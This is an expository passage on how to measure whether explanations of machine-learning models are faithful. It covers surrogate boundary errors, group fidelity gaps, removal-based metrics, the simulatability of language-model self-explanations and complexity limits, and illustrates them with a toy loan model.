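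Surrogates can score high on ordinary fidelity measures and still misplace the decision boundary. In one experiment on the Adult data, CLEAR's surrogates had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of their estimated boundary crossings were within 0.25 of the true ones. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates matched over 94% of classifications but got only 12% of the crossings right.

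Both can be true because the error in the crossing depends on the surrogate's slope as well as its error in probability. If a surrogate's probability is off by e near the boundary and rises by b per unit of a feature, its crossing is off by about e/b. LIME's surrogates for the credit data missed the model's probability by 0.08 on average at the explained input. For a feature with a slope of 0.1, that error moves the crossing by 0.8, more than three times the tolerance. The shift is largest for features with gentle slopes, and a model with many features tends to have plenty of them.

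Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, propose a related test called prescriptivity, which belongs to their evaluation toolkit LEAF. It finds the point x′ on the surrogate's boundary that is closest to the explained input, and asks the model for its probability there. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is

prescriptivity = 1 − |f(x′) − 0.5| / 0.5.

A score of 1 means x′ also lies exactly on the model's boundary. In one example, a neural network gave a 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features as the surrogate indicated, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced the network's score to 0.49, just across the decision boundary.

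Prescriptivity and ordinary local fidelity can rank surrogates differently. For one person in a dataset on drug use, LIME's surrogate had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP's only 0.375, but SHAP's surrogate led to a point closer to the model's boundary. Amparore and colleagues suggest that the true boundary nearby may be too curved for a linear surrogate to follow, even if the surrogate crosses it in the right place. For the neural networks and support vector machines they tested on the same dataset, neither method gave reliable directions.

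Crossing the boundary in the right place is a weak requirement. For the loan applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, the surrogate fitted on debt alone was equivalent to "approve if debt is below 0.4". The nearest point on its boundary is (0.4, 0.4), which lies on the model's diagonal boundary, so its prescriptivity is 1 even though it ignores savings. CLEAR's test would detect this problem, because the model's decision also flips when savings reach 0.6 and the surrogate predicts no such crossing. But CLEAR checks only one crossing per feature, so a surrogate whose boundary passed through both (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) but curved away from the diagonal between them would have no fidelity error.

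The two tests also use different units. CLEAR measures how far the explanation misplaces the boundary, in units of the feature, while LEAF measures how far the model's output is from the threshold. Where the model's probability is nearly flat, a badly misplaced boundary can therefore get a high prescriptivity. If the model returns only 0 or 1, prescriptivity is always 0. Units can differ even within one family of methods. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021), which extends CLEAR to images, gives the example of an X-ray with four regions filled in, for which the surrogate predicted a probability of 0.08 and the classifier gave 0.09. This "fidelity error" of 0.01 is a difference in probability, so it is not comparable with the 0.045 for glucose.

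### Surrogates that bend

A linear formula cannot fit a curve, however good the sampling. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* therefore proposes HF-LIME, which replaces LIME's linear formula with a sum of hinge functions. Each hinge function is zero up to some value of a feature and then rises or falls in a straight line. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features. HF-LIME also samples directly from a ball around the input, a technique taken from the earlier method LEMON, so it doesn't waste points on distant regions.

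The researchers tested HF-LIME on five datasets with three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths. On average, its root mean squared error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON had already cut LIME's error by 47% with linear surrogates, so better sampling accounts for much of the improvement. For a random forest on diabetes data with the narrowest neighbourhood, the error fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.036 with LEMON and 0.009 with HF-LIME.

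These are averages over the whole neighbourhood, so they don't establish that HF-LIME places the boundary any better, which was the reason for using hinges. They also lack a baseline, and adding one changes how some of the figures should be interpreted. For a neural network on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, LIME's error was 0.985, HF-LIME's was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5, so LIME did worse than a constant would have, and improving on it is weak evidence of a good fit. For a naive Bayes model on the same data and at the same width, HF-LIME and LEMON both had an error of 0.001. The model probably gave almost the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, in which case a constant would have scored about as well.

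### Fidelity for different groups of people

The regions in Burger's formula can be groups of people as well as distances from a target. One such group is applicants who have had little time to build up savings or debt, so both figures are below 0.5. The savings rule refuses all of them and the loan model approves half, so the rule's fidelity for this group is 50%. For applicants with savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.5, its fidelity is 100%.

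Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets, which cover income (Adult), US bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. For each person in the test data, they checked whether LIME's surrogate for that person gave the same decision as the model. They report how far agreement for the worst-served group falls below the average, and the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups. The figures below are for neural networks, in percentage points.

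| Dataset | Groups | Worst group below average | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Average fidelity was above 84% in every case. When the model was logistic regression, the largest difference between groups was 2.4 points, probably because a linear surrogate suits a linear model.

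The group with less faithful explanations can be the majority. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. For the Adult dataset, the shortfall is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other group makes up about a third of the data and the worse-served group about two-thirds. Men make up about two-thirds of Adult, so they presumably received the less faithful explanations.

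SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, because the shares it assigns to the features then add up exactly to the model's output for each person. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. Global surrogates also had gaps, and for the bar exam, the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below average.

Such gaps can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, and the surrogate approves 65% of men and 60% of women. An auditor who relies on the surrogate sees a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, here −5 points for men and +10 for women, which gives a distortion of 15 points. Because these errors are signed, equal label fidelity doesn't prevent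 distortion. If the surrogate matched 90% of the model's decisions for each sex, but all its mistakes were wrong refusals for men and wrong approvals for women, it would still distort the gap by 20 points.

Refitting LIME with extra weight on the points it had misclassified narrowed the gaps in fidelity between groups on three of the four datasets. Training a decision-tree surrogate on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. The researchers also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. This estimate is rough because its assumptions about human behaviour come from experiments on a different task. The gaps do not seem unique to this study. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites separate work by Dai and colleagues, who found that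 post-hoc explanations of neural networks quite often differ in fidelity between groups.

### What a fidelity report should state

A fidelity report should name the region it covers and give a separate score for inputs near the boundary. It should describe how the test inputs were sampled, how many could not occur in reality, and whether any were also used to fit the surrogate. It should also give a simple baseline's score on the same inputs and break the results down by the groups of people the model affects. For the savings rule, all of this fits in a small table. Burger advises against combining such checks into a single number, because their relative importance depends on the application.

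| Item | Result for "approve if savings exceed 0.5" |
|---|---|
| Region | 75% of decisions match over the whole square, and 53% where savings and debt differ by less than 0.1 |
| Sampling | applicants spread evenly over the square, none of them impossible or used for fitting |
| Baseline | refusing everyone matches 50% in both regions, so the rule's skill is 0.50 overall and 0.05 near the boundary |
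| Groups | 50% match for applicants with savings and debt both below 0.5, and 100% for those with savings above 0.5 and debt below 0.5 |

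## Scoring explanations that make no predictions of their own

Unlike a surrogate, a feature attribution or verbal explanation produces no decisions to compare with the bank's. For example, SHAP assigned −0.05 to both savings and debt for the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6. A verbal explanation might be "we refused the loan because of your debt". To score such explanations, researchers derive a prediction about the model from the explanation and check whether it is correct.

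### Removing the named features

If a feature really drove a decision, taking it away should change the decision. A removal test works as follows.

1. Pick the features with the largest attributions.
2. Replace their values with a neutral filler, such as the average value or a black pixel, and query the model. The decision should change.
3. Restore them, replace all the other features instead, and query again. The decision should stay the same.

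Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, give a formula for each half of the test. Write y for the true class of an input x, and 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. Then

Fid+ = average of (1[f(x) = y] − 1[f(x without the named features) = y])

Fid− = average of (1[f(x) = y] − 1[f(x with only the named features) = y]).

The ideal result is a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0. Both formulas use the true label y, so they measure lost accuracy. Replacing y with the model's original decision makes them measure agreement with the model instead, and each score is then the share of decisions that change.

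Suppose the bank explains each decision by naming the feature farther from its average of 0.5, or debt if the two are tied. The filler value is also 0.5.

| Savings | Debt | Decision | Named feature | Decision without it | Decision with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | refuse | debt | refuse | refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | refuse | debt | approve | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | approve | savings | refuse | approve |
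| 0.3 | 0.1 | approve | debt | refuse | approve |

Removing the named feature changes three of the four decisions, so Fid+ is 0.75. Keeping only the named feature changes none of them, so Fid− is 0. The explanation of the first applicant's refusal isn't wrong, even though removing debt alone cannot reverse it. Savings and debt counted equally against the applicant, and either one is enough for a refusal.

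Other versions of the test use the model's probability instead of its decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits DeYoung and colleagues with the names "comprehensiveness", for the drop in probability when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", for the drop when only those features remain. The model gives the second applicant a 0.6 probability of refusal. Removing debt lowers this to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.15. Keeping only debt raises it to 0.65, so sufficiency is −0.05. The probability cannot fall below zero, so comprehensiveness cannot be much above 0.5 for applicants close to the boundary, however good the explanation.

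For images, researchers usually remove pixels gradually, most important first, and average the model's probability over all the steps. This average is the deletion score, and lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blank image, add the most important pixels first, and take the same average, so higher is better.

Another measure, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require anyone to decide which features count as important. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, describe it as the reverse of fidelity, hence its name, infidelity. It treats each attribution φ as a claim about how much the output moves per unit of the feature:

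infidelity = average over changes I of (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))².

Here I lists the amount subtracted from each feature, and I · φ is the drop in output that the attributions imply. For the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, subtracting 0.1 from savings and adding 0.2 to debt lowers the bank's probability from 0.4 to 0.25. Attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 imply a drop of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which matches the actual drop. Attributions that ignore savings, 0 and −0.5, imply a drop of 0.10, so the squared error is 0.0025. A perfect infidelity is 0, and there is no upper limit.

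### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests query the model on damaged inputs. A photograph with a black patch in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer may change because the picture is strange rather than because the patch covered something important. Zheng and colleagues found that tests using plain removal sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known truth.

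The scores also depend on the filler, even when the model and the explanations stay the same. If the filler in the loan example is 0 instead of 0.5, removing debt now reverses the first applicant's refusal but no longer reverses the fourth applicant's approval. Fid+ is still 0.75, although a different applicant fails. Fid− rises from 0 to 0.25, because the model refuses the fourth applicant with a debt of 0.1 and no savings.

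*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for linear models in general. With a filler of 0, the attributions with the best deletion score multiply each feature's weight by its value, while with random noise they use the weight alone. The paper also compares over 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, where the ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the filler. Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. None of the existing fillers tested both removed the information and left a normal-looking input.

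A misleading explanation can get a high insertion score. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built attribution maps by optimising the insertion score directly. These maps had the highest scores on every network tested, but they were fragmented and noisy, and the same procedure could make a network recognise the target object in an all-black image. When Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, about 80% of the insertion score remained on the convolutional networks, so most of it didn't depend on those channels.

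A removal score is also not enough to decide which of several explanations to believe. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Three attribution methods scored within 0.02 of each other on how often disturbing the top-ranked stop changed the decision, but they highlighted different kinds of feature.

### F-Fidelity

One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the named features removed, so that such inputs no longer fall outside its training data. In this method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the pattern of removed features can reveal the decision. Suppose an explanation method always names savings for approved applicants and debt for refused ones. The retrained model can then predict the decision from which of the two boxes is blank, without needing either figure. Its accuracy stays high, and the removed features look unimportant. ROAR also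 needs a new model for every explanation method tested.

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids the leak by training on random gaps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which random elements are missing, up to a fixed share β of each input.
2. Take the elements that the explanation ranks highest, and remove a random part of them, never more than β of the whole input.
3. Estimate how often the copy still gives the right class, and subtract this from its accuracy on intact inputs. This replaces Fid+. Removing low-ranked elements in the same way replaces Fid−.

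If an image has 1,000 pixels, an explanation names 400 of them, and β is 10%, a test that removed half of the named pixels would delete 200. F-Fidelity deletes only 100, because the copy was not trained on images with more pixels removed.

To check whether this works, the researchers needed explanations whose order of quality they knew, so they added increasing amounts of random noise to good ones. A sound test should rank the noisiest last. The table gives the rank correlation between the known order and the ranking from the removal half of each test, with the sign set so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that removes random parts without fine-tuning. SmoothGrad Squared and Grad-CAM are attribution methods for images, and Integrated Gradients is the one used for text.

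| Data and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

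On the second row, plain removal and ROAR scored the noisier explanations higher, and only F-Fidelity got the order roughly right. On the other rows, R-Fidelity did just as well as F-Fidelity, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less, and at random. For text, plain removal already ranked the explanations perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler test wherever a model still works well with parts missing.

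These results concern only rankings, so they don't establish how much faithfulness a given F-Fidelity value represents. A score of 1.0 is hardly a sensible target when the test may delete only a tenth of the input. The scores also describe the fine-tuned copy, which may make decisions slightly differently from the model in use. A stricter approach requires the original model itself to have been trained on damaged inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a faithful attribution, which allows the test to change inputs only in ways that the model's training covered.

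### Tests against a known answer

With a model that people can read, it's possible to skip removal and compare the explanation with the model's actual workings. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, do this with decision trees. The true features for a case are those that the tree consults on the way to its answer. Then

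recall = true features that the explanation names ÷ all true features

precision = true features that the explanation names ÷ all features it names.

In an example from Velmurugan and colleagues, a tree classifies a patient as diabetic after checking only glucose and the number of pregnancies. An explanation that named glucose, age and weight would have a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. When they applied their approach to LIME and SHAP, they found that fidelity depended on the model, the explanation method and the complexity of the data, and they could not call either method better. They caution that success on a simple tree doesn't imply success on a complex model.

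In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang tested LIME and SHAP on models closer to complex ones, neural networks built from a common type of unit called the ReLU. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear formula inside each, which software can extract exactly. The researchers trained small networks on German credit data, varied the number of regions, and checked how many of the top five features LIME and SHAP put in the right position. At 634 regions, the averages were 12.8% for LIME and 18.8% for SHAP. The networks with the most regions were also badly overfitted, and some of the mismatch arises because the extracted formula describes the slope at the applicant's exact position, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

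*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran a similar test on a language model. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a single edit and checked whether attributions ranked the internal features affected by the edit above random ones. A random ranking would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for removals.

Fidelity metrics can also be tested on explanations known to be correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, and took the explanations directly from the trees. They argued that any good fidelity metric should give these explanations a perfect score, since they were correct by construction. The researchers computed four metrics on 2,000 images with a black background and 2,000 with textured backgrounds. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate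 correlate the importance of the removed parts with the change in output, while Region Perturbation measures how far the output falls as the important regions are removed.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

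According to the abstract, the best metric was 30% away from the expected value, but by these figures it was 21% away on black backgrounds and 51% away on textured ones. Blacking out pixels barely changes an image that is mostly black, so the experiment with black backgrounds produced fewer strange inputs. This is probably why three of the four metrics did better there.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, but the poor scores may come partly from the explanations they tested. A tree's path shows which pixels it used, but not how much importance each should get. The researchers assigned importance using the impurity criterion, which measures how well a question sorts the training data. Infidelity compares attributions with changes in the output, a different quantity, so an explanation could name exactly the right pixels and still not score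 0. Region Perturbation has a related problem, since a correct explanation cannot make the output fall by 1 if the output has less than that to fall. The experiment does establish that a low score on these metrics does not prove an explanation is bad, and that the same kind of explanation can score very differently when only the background changes.

### Predicting a model from what it writes

Researchers can test a language model's written explanation by showing it to a reader, either a person or another language model, who predicts how the first model will answer a changed question. They use this method because written explanations seldom come with a ranked list of features to delete. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect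 the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation was misleading, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

The basic score is the share of the model's answers that the reader predicts correctly. The reader has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong, so *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its reader that working out the correct answer is not enough. The test also works for feature attributions once someone puts them into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), attributions that pointed to whole sentences helped the reader most, and rewriting an attribution in more fluent prose added very little.

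A reader can often guess the model's answer without any explanation, which makes the basic score too flattering. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each reader predict twice, with and without the explanation, and compute

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a reader's prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 0.3. A gain of 1 means the reader predicts everything correctly, and a negative gain means the explanations make the reader less accurate.

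Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Explanations from all 18 models helped the readers, with normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37 and absolute gains in accuracy of 4 to 11 points.

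For the ten models whose misleading explanations were counted, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the four men, contradicting that principle.

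Much of the gain doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88% to 95% as large. The remaining advantage was consistent across all five model families, and they take it as evidence that models have self-knowledge that outsiders lack. Randomness also limits the score, because a reader cannot reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have a gain of only 0.78.

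The result also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions and two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Human readers also improved.

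*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers collected surprising behaviours from realistic conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the two parameters were renamed a and b. The researchers then trained models to explain such behaviours. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers also found no sign of self-knowledge, since a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data. They had selected their cases for being unexpected, which may be why explanations did worse than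 on the ordinary records that Mayne and colleagues used.

### What a perfect score reveals about the boundary

The applicant with savings of 0.6 and debt of 0.8 passes both halves of the removal test, which shows that the decision changes somewhere between a debt of 0.8 and the filler, 0.5. The bank's boundary is at 0.6, but the result would be the same if it were at 0.79 or 0.51, so the applicant doesn't learn how much to pay off. Fid+ is also too easy to satisfy very close to the boundary. In a model with many features, removing almost anything that counted against a narrowly refused applicant would reverse the refusal, so an explanation could name trivial features and score 1.0. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) mentions a variant, the Minimal Deletion Set, that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class and so comes closer to measuring distance from the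 boundary.

An infidelity of 0 is much more informative. It means that f(x − I) = f(x) − I · φ for essentially every change I in the test, so the attributions and the original output together reproduce the model's probability throughout the tested neighbourhood, as a linear surrogate with perfect fidelity would. For the applicant with a probability of 0.4, attributions of +0.5 for savings and −0.5 for debt correctly show that the decision changes once savings rise by more than 0.2 relative to debt. This inference holds only if the neighbourhood reaches the boundary and the model is linear all the way there.

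Perfect recall and precision on a decision tree don't show where the boundary is. The tree in Velmurugan and colleagues' example splits at a glucose level of 127.5. If it split at 150 instead, an explanation that named glucose and pregnancies would still score perfectly on both.

For written explanations, the meaning of a score depends on the changed questions used to test the reader. If none of them changes the model's answer, a reader who always predicts "same as before" scores 100% and learns nothing about the boundary. If the questions fall on both sides of the boundary, a reader who predicts every answer correctly has located it to within the gaps between the questions. Those gaps can be wide. Mayne and colleagues sorted numerical features into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so even a normalised gain of 1 would not show at what age within a band the model changes its answer.

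## The trade-off between a faithful explanation and a simple one

A copy of the model would pass every fidelity test, but people who cannot follow the model could not follow the copy either. A surrogate therefore has to be simpler than the model, and simplifying usually costs fidelity. As an optimisation problem, the task is to choose the surrogate g that minimises

D(g, f) + λ · C(g).

D is the explanation's disagreement with the model over the evaluation distribution, C is a measure of complexity, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and λ is how much fidelity the user will give up to avoid one more unit of complexity. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that LIME and similar methods minimise a sum of this form. For example, LIME's limit of K features amounts to a penalty that is zero up to K features and infinite beyond that.

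### A staircase for the loan model

In this example, the loan model's threshold is 0.5 and applicants are spread evenly over the square. The surrogate is a decision tree in which each question compares one feature with a fixed number, such as "is debt below 0.2?". The tree divides the square into k horizontal strips of equal height. In each strip, it approves the applicants whose savings are greater than the value at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip.

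The tree's boundary is a staircase that climbs along the diagonal. In each strip it gets two triangles wrong, each with an area of 1/(8k²), so the total disagreement across k strips is 1/(4k). Each strip needs two leaves, one for approval and one for refusal, so a tree with L leaves has a disagreement of 1/(2L). Minimising 1/(2L) + λL gives L = 1/√(2λ), which is where the last column comes from.

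| Leaves | Strips | Fidelity | λ at which this tree is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.999 | 0.000002 |

With a λ of 0.005, another leaf is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by at least half a percentage point, so the tree should stop at ten leaves. Halving the disagreement always takes twice as many leaves, so the last fraction of a point requires by far the most additional leaves.

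No other tree of this kind does better with the same number of leaves. Each leaf is a rectangle, so a leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal spanning a width w of savings also contains the whole square around that stretch. The model approves half of that square and refuses the other half, so the leaf misclassifies an area of at least w²/2. The widths of all the stretches add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives a minimum total error of 1/(2L) again. No finite tree therefore scores 1.0.

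But the rule "approve if savings exceed debt" scores 1.0 with a single comparison. The trees needed so many leaves only because each split could test just one feature. If another bank instead approves applicants when their savings exceed 0.5 and their debt is below 0.5, a tree with three leaves reproduces its decisions exactly, while the best single straight line matches about 92% of them. How much fidelity a short explanation loses therefore depends on the kinds of rules it can use.

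### Rao's theorems

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses a measure of complexity that hardly depends on the language. This measure, called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(g), is how many bits the shortest program for computing a function g takes up. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator between the two languages. A programming language can express both staircases and comparisons, so the loan model has a very small K.

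Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

However, a single differing input may not lower fidelity. Suppose the bank keeps its rule but refuses one applicant who has no debt and whose savings are a particular random number with 1,000 digits. Writing down that number takes about 3,300 bits, so the plain rule "savings exceed debt" is now far simpler than the model. The two differ, as the theorem requires, but only at a single point, which has no area, so the plain rule's fidelity over the square is still 1.0. This example contradicts Rao's further claim that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero.

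Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to what people can read, although Rao equates it with the mental effort of understanding. A short loop can draw the 500-leaf staircase, so its K is almost the same as that of the 10-leaf staircase, but someone reading the trees would notice a large difference. A program that approves the nth applicant if the nth digit of π is even takes only a few lines, but no reader could predict its decisions without running it. Rao acknowledges that K can't be computed in general and offers estimates for particular kinds of surrogate, such as |T| log |T| bits for a tree with |T| nodes.

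A model's size doesn't determine its complexity. A network with a billion weights may have learned only to compare savings with debt, in which case a one-line rule explains its decisions perfectly. Rao also proves that if a program of C bits computes the model, there is an explanation of C bits with no error. So the gap theorem rules out a short, perfect explanation only when the model's behaviour is complicated, and it can't be used to tell which models those are. Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation draws partly on the idea that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model. Such an explanation could still be much shorter than the model, because the same function can have descriptions of very different lengths.

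Some functions have no short description. Suppose a bank asks ten yes-or-no questions and permanently decides by coin toss how to treat each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. Rao shows by counting programs that a much shorter explanation will almost certainly get at least a quarter of these cases wrong. (Rao states the result for explanations nearly as long as the full table of 1,024 bits, but the proof only supports it for explanations less than a fifth as long, here about 170 bits.) A trained model is unlikely to be this hard to simplify. A model that predicts new cases well has captured some regularity in the data, and regularities make a shorter description possible.

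Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can demand unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The gap theorem is too weak to establish this, because an explanation can differ from the model on a single input and still have negligible error.

### More features and smaller neighbourhoods

Rao also studies how the length of an explanation grows with the number of features. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, one can approximate it by dividing the input space into equal cells and recording the output at the centre of each. For the loan model, whose L is about 0.71, ten slices per feature are enough to get every probability right to within 0.05. That makes 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten.

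This is only an upper bound, because the method it describes always works but may not give the shortest explanation. For example, a linear formula for ten features needs eleven numbers. Rao also gives a lower bound, but when solved for the length of the explanation, it grows only in proportion to the number of features.

A different counting argument shows that exponential growth in explanation length is unavoidable for the worst models. If a model has a small bump in each of N cells, and each bump points either up or down, there are 2^N possible models. When the bumps are taller than the permitted error, no single explanation is accurate for two of these models. Fewer than 2^N programs are shorter than N bits, so at least one model needs an explanation of N bits or more. Whether a particular bank's model resembles these worst cases depends on what it has learned.

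Rao claims that an explanation can be short if it only has to be accurate near one input. To be accurate to within δ in a ball of radius r, it needs a length that grows with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the model's output then barely changes within the ball, and repeating the output at the centre is accurate enough. For the loan model and an error of 0.05, that radius is 0.07. Around the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, "The probability is about 0.4" is accurate throughout the ball, but the ball doesn't reach the decision boundary, the diagonal, which is 0.14 away. For larger balls, Rao describes a program that looks up the right value for each small region. The proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those values, and their number again grows exponentially with the number of features.

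### Coverage

The size of the region an explanation describes is a third quantity to weigh against fidelity and complexity. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call it coverage in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. In one of their toy examples, a tree with seven leaves matched 92% of a black box's decisions over the whole input space. On a suitable smaller region, a tree of the same size could match at least 92%, or a smaller tree could match 92%.

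A user can fix any one of fidelity, complexity and coverage, and trade the other two against each other. For example, a bank that wants at most three coefficients might ask how far from the applicant the explanation can reach before its fidelity drops below 95%. When two explanations are equally faithful and equally complex, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with more coverage because it generalises further. They doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a tiny region would be much use.

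A feature's effect can change sign with coverage, as it did with LIME's width in Molnar's example. Poyiadzi and colleagues explained one decision of a neural network on the two-moons data by fitting logistic regressions to balls of different radii around the same point. Fidelity generally rose as the balls shrank, but the coefficient of the first feature was positive for the largest ball and negative for smaller ones. To check that this was not due to sampling, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, and one of the coefficients still changed sign. The choice of radius may therefore determine whether a feature appears to count for or against an applicant. They suggest showing users explanations at a range of radii instead of searching for the correct one.

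Shrinking the region doesn't always raise fidelity. A smooth curve looks straighter close up, so a linear surrogate fits it better in a small neighbourhood. But the loan model's diagonal boundary looks the same at every scale, so a tree with a single cut on savings matches exactly 75% of decisions in any square centred on it, however small. Around the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, a tree reaches 1.0 once the square is at most 0.2 wide, but only because the square no longer crosses the boundary and the tree is a single leaf that refuses everyone.

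### Short explanations with a guarantee

Koriche and colleagues ask how much a short explanation's fidelity reveals about the people it seems to describe. In one example, a bank approves a loan. An explanation that guarantees approval for everyone who fits it might need six conditions, including income, length of employment and citizenship. A shorter explanation lists only an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions are refused, the shorter explanation has a relevance error of 0.02.

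Koriche and colleagues extend this idea from lists of conditions to weighted sums. Each case consists of yes-or-no conditions, coded as +1 and −1. An explanation gives weights w to at most k of them, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output exactly for the explained case x. For a customer with an interest rate of 8%, the explanation might be that a low debt ratio took 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history added 11. They recommend a k of four or five, citing psychological research on how many interacting variables people can handle.

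Write w·z for the weighted sum of a case z. The two errors are

relevance error = average of (f(z) − f(x))² / 4 over cases with w·z = w·x

fidelity error = average of (w·z − f(z))² / 4 over all cases.

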